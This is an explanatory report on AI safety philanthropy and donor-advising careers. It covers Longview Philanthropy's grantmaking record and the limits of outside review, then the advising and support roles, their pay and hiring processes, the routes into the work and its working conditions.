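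ARC Evals wanted each large new AI system tested before its release. If a system proved capable of causing a catastrophe, its developer would have to give strong guarantees that the system would not cause one. ARC Evals worked mainly on the testing, and had already examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. Longview cited its "strong plan for contributing to AI governance and promising early progress". The money would go mainly to staff and possibly to computing. ARC Evals needed millions of dollars over the next 18 months, of which this grant could cover only a small part.

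In an overview of the fund's 2024 report, Longview Philanthropy summarised the result as "Automated AI evaluations" and referred readers to the full report. METR soon won support from much larger donors through the Audacious Project, a group of funders that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In its 2026 review of grantmaking, 80,000 Hours counts METR's graph of the tasks that AI systems can complete among the most influential work in the field.

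Longview chose a successful organisation early, which is some evidence of good judgement. That success is much weaker evidence that the $220,000 made a difference, since METR had other funders and might have found the money elsewhere. The 2023 report contains no numerical predictions to compare with the outcome and no arguments against the grant. Townsend found that Longview's internal files nearly always included arguments against a grant, but Giving What We Can, which wrote the public reports at the time, had left them out.

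### How good are Longview's grants?

Townsend's review is the most detailed outside evidence. He was impressed by the grants he saw, and Giving What We Can recommended the fund to donors. For one older grant, he compared Longview's forecasts with public information and found that the recipient had done as well as predicted or better. But forecasts were optional, and Longview told him it checked them only when considering a renewal. If staff rarely go back to failed grants, they may not discover which of their judgements were wrong.

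The review has serious limits, most of which Townsend points out himself. Giving What We Can had started the fund and asked Longview to run it, and the two organisations belonged to the same legal entity. Townsend's team spent about ten working days on each organisation it assessed, including planning and discussion, and saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded. He could not tell whether another dollar would do more good at Longview's fund or at the Long-Term Future Fund. The review also predates most of Longview's AI grantmaking team, which grew from two people in early 2025 to six by the end of that year.

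New public evidence will be harder to find. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* says the fund has closed to new donations after granting more than $3.5 million since 2022. Longview decided that it was better suited to advising major donors, and that a public fund covering several causes took too much time. It planned to publish a final report on the fund in 2026. Its reports on the much larger Frontier AI Fund are private.

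Some of this secrecy is justified. An organisation may be discussing a sensitive security problem, or an applicant may not want their employer to know they plan to leave. Zhang and colleagues report that 25 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked it to keep their names out of its public report. Outside review is still possible, however. Townsend read confidential files and published his conclusions without naming the grantees, and Longview could invite an independent reviewer to do the same for the Frontier AI Fund.

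### Shared assumptions

An independent reviewer might be hard to find within the field. Campos and Schiff describe how a few early organisations shaped its main concepts, and how effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, later influenced its culture. They cite other writers' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Longview's chief executive first encountered effective giving at a talk by Giving What We Can, which later reviewed Longview's grants. Good Ventures has also helped to pay Longview's running costs (Good Ventures, *Longview Philanthropy*, 2024). None of this shows that a particular grant was bad. But two expert advisers who learned about AI risk from the same people may make the same mistake, so asking both will not reveal it.

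Written objections help, and people in this community disagree about grants. The forum commenter who endorsed the Frontier AI Fund expected it to support AI safety charities that could use extra money very well. The commenter declined to endorse only one part of Longview's work, the Digital Sentience Fund, and described this view as weakly held and based on little investigation. The commenter worried that the fund would support miscellaneous research and recruitment instead of first working out what would help prevent an AI takeover or improve the long-run future.

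The fund's manager replied that he shared the second aim. The commenter still doubted that broad recruitment would serve it, because newcomers might study whether present AI systems are conscious, and nobody could later steer them towards the questions that mattered most. According to a further reply, society will decide through politics which kinds of AI minds to create, so a community with a reputation for good research would be valuable preparation. The commenter also said they knew of no great project that the fund had missed. The disagreement was therefore more about what the fund should try to achieve than about how well Longview chooses grants. A donor who shares the commenter's doubts can give only to the Frontier AI Fund.

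### When donors reject the advice

Even a well-investigated recommendation has no effect if the donor rejects it. Donors can also withdraw from a whole area. In its review of grantmaking, 80,000 Hours gives the example of Good Ventures, which stopped funding some causes that Coefficient had supported with its money, despite their long relationship.

An adviser cannot rule this out, because the donor's right to decide is part of what Longview offers. A donor may also have good reasons, such as knowledge the adviser lacks or a moral view she does not share. She can still ask a departing donor to give grantees plenty of notice and pay for a final year. Coefficient has been working with more funders besides Good Ventures, which *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes as part of a major change in direction. Its grantmakers can then approach other donors when one refuses,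 although they can refuse too.

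## What skills does the job need, and how do people enter it?

Few people at Longview Philanthropy have donor advising as their main job. On its staff list, Koji Flynn-Do is the only person in the advising department with the title of adviser. Most of the others in the department manage donor records, prepare for meetings or write. Someone who wants to help donors choose AI safety grants could therefore apply for at least four kinds of job, which suit different people.

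### The main roles

A senior adviser looks after a group of donors. In late 2025 Longview wanted an AI Philanthropy Advisor with expertise in AI safety and governance and skill in building relationships, but it did not plan to advertise the job. Coefficient Giving gave the fullest public description of such a job when it advertised for a senior adviser in the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2026. The adviser would find new donors, meet them at dinners and conferences, make the case for urgent grants, and help donors decide when to give and what mix of projects to fund. Coefficient wanted someone who could have worked as a programme officer on one of its own grantmaking teams but preferred working with people outside the organisation. It was interested in candidates from AI companies, think tanks, consulting and investment research, and considered fundraising experience a plus.

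Longview Philanthropy put more weight on fundraising when it sought a head of advising in 2025. It asked for extensive experience raising money from very wealthy people and offered to teach the new head about AI and Longview's other causes. The job was largely managing staff, events and donor strategy, and taking on clients personally was optional. An adviser who discusses AI grants with researchers every week has less time to learn about AI after starting.

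An account manager prepares a senior colleague for each donor meeting and afterwards keeps the promises that colleague made. A day's work might include researching a prospective donor's past gifts, writing a briefing, recording what a client decided, and reminding a grantmaker that a report is due. Longview Philanthropy wanted account managers to log every contact with a donor within 48 hours. It looked for strong project management, skill with donor databases, and preferably experience with wealthy donors. Longview Philanthropy's *Development Officer* (2025) describes a similar post for which fundraising experience was only a bonus, but candidates had to be comfortable holding the chief executive to deadlines.

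Grantmakers who also advise donors spend most of their time on projects. Longview Philanthropy called the advising work "optional but preferred" in its 2025 notice for AI grantmakers. For its generalist post, it would consider people who had evaluated grants unrelated to AI. For US policy posts in 2026, Longview was interested in people from government, political campaigns, national security and law. It said it cared more about the level candidates could reach after three to six months than their level when they applied.

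Writers turn the grantmakers' reasoning into documents for donors. In March 2026, a Longview Philanthropy programme officer whose forum name is aog advertised for a contractor to write grant recommendations, memos and explainers, sometimes on the same day as the request. The contract was initially for three months, preferably at 20 or more hours a week. Longview's *Head of Content* describes a more senior job, which includes managing writers and choosing speakers for donor events. Longview expected at least five years' relevant experience for it.

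### The skills in practice

Suppose a chip designer is considering a grant for the chip location check that Longview wanted to fund. She asks whether a smuggler could fool the servers that time the chip's replies. Her adviser should know that a smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the replies, but cannot make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. He should also know that this protection fails if someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip, since another device could then answer in its place. If he isn't sure, he should admit it and ask a grantmaker.

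Advisers also learn things that clients want to keep private. A researcher might mention that he is about to leave his company and sell his shares, which would interest his employer, journalists and charities seeking donations. His adviser has to tell colleagues enough to plan his giving without spreading the news. Longview told applicants for its head of advising job that it would name donors only later in the hiring process, under strict confidentiality. Trust also depends on honesty. If the same researcher wants to fund a friend's weak project, the adviser should tell him it is weak, even though he may take his money elsewhere.

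Judging people is harder to learn from reading. A donor may ask whether a brilliant researcher could run a think tank, and an adviser can't tell that from the researcher's papers. In its review of grantmaking, 80,000 Hours says it is a good sign if a would-be grantmaker has a record of hiring people who did well, or of introducing people who went on to work well together. The same experience should help an adviser. The review's author often heard grantmakers doubt that someone would "come across well on Capitol Hill". That can be a fair concern about a policy project, but it can also favour people who resemble those already in Washington. When outside experts disagree about a plan, the adviser needs to know enough to decide whose opinion to trust.

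A written recommendation has to interest the donor without overselling the project. Suppose 20 of a fellowship's 30 graduates now work in AI policy, but eight of them had accepted their jobs before it began. A good writer would find this out and tell the donor, and would add that some of the other 12 might have found work without the fellowship. The donor may still want to pay for it, and she will have less reason to feel misled later.

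A grant can fail without reliable follow-up, though this needs less expertise. Say a client agrees on Monday to support a new organisation if she sees a budget by Friday, and the founder has a job offer that expires the week after. The account manager has to get the budget from the founder, have a grantmaker check it, and make sure the client has read it. If he forgets, the founder may take the job instead.

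### What different donors expect

A traditional philanthropist may have spent decades giving to universities and hospitals, whose fundraisers treated her very well. She is likely to expect the same from Longview, including well-run meetings and an adviser who remembers what she cares about. Her adviser also has to explain AI risk without jargon.

An AI researcher with company equity may know more about the technology than the adviser. Coefficient Giving says its donors tend to be deeply informed about AI and to care a lot about cost-effectiveness. Such a donor will probably ask what another $1 million would achieve and why nobody else has funded the work. According to aog, many of Longview's donors will notice if a technical detail is wrong. But training models doesn't prepare a researcher to read a charity's accounts or judge a plan to influence Congress, so the researcher may need more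 help than he expects.

Some donors fit neither description. A retired investor new to AI may still want to see every calculation, so advisers should ask new clients how they like to make decisions.

### Pay

AI safety organisations pay donor advisers well by the standards of ordinary philanthropy. A useful comparison is *Philanthropic Advisor*, a job notice from the Boston consultancy The Philanthropic Initiative, which asks for at least five or six years' professional experience. The consultancy's advisers run grant and scholarship programmes for clients, research social issues and help with strategic planning.

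| Post | Date of notice | Annual base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Account manager, Longview Philanthropy (New York or San Francisco) | January 2026 | $90,000–110,000 |
| AI programme associate, Longview Philanthropy | June 2025 | $105,000–140,000 |
| AI programme officer, Longview Philanthropy | June 2025 | $140,000–170,000 |
| AI programme director, Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | $160,000–195,000 |
| US AI policy grantmaker, all levels, Longview Philanthropy | June 2026 | $120,000–240,000 or more |
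| Senior adviser, Coefficient Giving | April 2026 | $295,000 |
| Philanthropic adviser, The Philanthropic Initiative | February 2026 | $65,000–84,000 |

In these notices, Longview contributes 10% of base pay to retirement, and Coefficient Giving contributes $24,500. Coefficient expected to pay the head of its new advisory practice about $508,000 in total. It did not expect a fundraising background by default, and suggested that a partner at a consulting firm might suit the job.

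Longview offers even its account managers more than the Boston consultancy offers its advisers. Coefficient's senior adviser earns at least three and a half times as much as the consultancy's advisers, but the job is more senior. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends global health charities, is a fairer comparison with Coefficient. In July 2026, it offered $220,000 for a senior philanthropy adviser in the Bay Area, according to *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. Coefficient's base pay is about a third higher.

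### How organisations hire

Longview's hiring process for AI grantmakers in 2025 began with a short application form and a 30-minute interview. Candidates then did a paid task of two to six hours, at $100 an hour, followed by a longer interview and reference checks. The last stage was a trial of two to five days, normally in person, for which Longview paid an honorarium and travel costs. Applicants for the account manager posts earned $50 an hour for a task of the same length and discussed it in a later interview. Some finalists might also have to do a further task or a trial of several days. For the US policy posts in 2026, Longview promised a faster process of interviews, paid tests and references, with a deadline of 11 June and offers in July.

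Paid tasks give people who haven't worked for well-known employers a chance to show what they can do. A trial of up to five days is harder for someone with a full-time job or young children, although Longview says it tries to be flexible. Coefficient says it may use AI in the first screening, including to detect whether candidates used AI to write their applications, but that its staff make every decision.

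Outsiders may never see some of the most relevant vacancies. Longview planned to fill its AI Philanthropy Advisor role in a closed round, probably without listing it on its website. It did mention the role in a forum post, and people could ask about it by email. Flynn-Do, who now has a similar title, had previously consulted for Longview on nuclear weapons policy.

In a comment, aog suggests that employers hire this way because they find it hard to tell whether a stranger is excellent. They may prefer one candidate they know to be very good over several who might be better. Candidates are easier to hire if they have public writing, credentials or experts who can vouch for them. The practice is understandable for a job that involves confidential conversations with very rich people, but it also favours people who already know the staff and may share their assumptions, which makes the field's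 narrowness harder to correct.

Candidates should therefore talk to people at these organisations before a job appears. They can also send a general application through Longview Philanthropy's *Careers* page. Staff read every application and keep it on file, but they do not reply to all of them.

### Routes into the work

Flynn-Do entered donor advising from policy and research. According to *Koji Flynn-Do*, a LawAI profile from his earlier job there, he studied mathematics and statistics and co-founded the Secure AI Project, which develops and campaigns for AI policy. He then became chief of staff for US policy at LawAI. He had also researched how to divide philanthropic money at Founders Pledge, so he knew something about donors as well as AI.

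Alysha Glenn, Longview Philanthropy's chief partnerships officer, took a very different route. Her Longview profile describes more than 15 years of advising major donors and guiding philanthropic strategy for organisations such as Mercy Corps and Human Rights Watch. People earlier in such a career can find more junior posts outside AI safety. In 2025 GiveWell sought a philanthropy associate with at least three years in fundraising, client management or similar work. For its senior post, it wanted experience with donors giving six or seven figures, or with similarly demanding clients. A fundraiser who wants to move into AI safety could start with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, which 80,000 Hours recommends to experts from other fields who want to become grantmakers.

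People can also enter through a support job. Account managers and development officers see how advisers work and may draft letters to donors, so they can build relevant experience. Debbie Kim, a development officer at Longview, has a degree in art history and archaeology and previously worked in donor operations at GiveWell and the Obama Foundation, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Debbie Kim*. General operations work is a less promising route. Longview Philanthropy's *Business Operations Analyst/Associate* (2026) discourages applicants who mainly want to do grantmaking or fundraising and see operations as a way into it.

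These careers show that each starting point can lead to a job at Longview, but they don't show how many people tried the same route and failed.

People with none of this experience can practise by evaluating projects in writing. 80,000 Hours suggests this to would-be grantmakers and recommends published grant reports as material. A would-be adviser could take Longview's 2023 grant to METR, write the case against it that the public report left out, and predict what the money would achieve before looking up what happened. They could then rewrite the evaluation as two pages for a donor with no technical background, which would give an employer a sample of their work to judge.

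Formal training is scarce, and the best-known option, the Impactful Philanthropy programme from the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, has changed. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Impactful Philanthropy* describes the 2026 round as an eight-week course for about six to ten people founding new organisations, whereas 80,000 Hours' August 2026 review of grantmaking says the programme trains people in grantmaking and in advising the wealthy. The organisers covered participants' costs and offered a chance of seed funding. They were especially interested in people who had advised wealthy donors, and Charity Entrepreneurship listed advice for such donors among the ideas it was exploring. The programme's page gives dates only for June and July 2026, so applicants would need to check whether there will be another round.

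Ambitious Impact has also run a seven-week grantmaking course for funders, grantmakers and philanthropic advisers, with one week in London. The August 2025 course covered food, climate and animal welfare, and the organisers were taking expressions of interest for another in late 2025 or early 2026. People who want conventional training could consider Stanford PACS's *Education for Philanthropy Professionals*, which combined a week on campus with online sessions in November 2026. The Stanford course would probably help more with the profession than with AI safety.

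### Working conditions and drawbacks

There are few entry-level posts. Even Longview's account managers need to handle complex work for several senior people at once, and 80,000 Hours reports that junior grantmaking jobs are hard to get because funders are careful about whom they trust with millions of dollars. Longview had no published career ladder in late 2025, but promotion can be quick. Longview's president, Katie Hearsum, joined as an operations analyst in 2021 and became chief operating officer in less than three years. She thought self-directed people progressed fastest, and that Longview would not suit someone who wanted a clear path.

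Hearsum said she worked an average of 48 hours a week, excluding holidays, and that some other leaders worked more. She almost never finished everything she had planned for the day. Colleagues supported her in limiting her hours, but she had to turn down or postpone work herself. Staff were spread over eight time zones, and changes to internal systems sometimes confused them. The workload has probably grown since then. By May 2026 Longview had revised its figure for money directed in 2025 up to more than $70 million across all causes, and it was aiming for about $200 million in 2026.

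Advisers also get little public credit. Their best work may be a private conversation that persuades someone to give, and they usually can't show the resulting memo to a future employer. 80,000 Hours describes a similar problem for grantmakers, who do much of their work in private and may find that employers outside AI safety place little value on their experience. Account managers and fundraisers should find it easier to leave the field, since universities and hospitals also need people to look after major donors. An adviser whose main strength is knowing which AI safety projects lack money has fewer jobs to move to.
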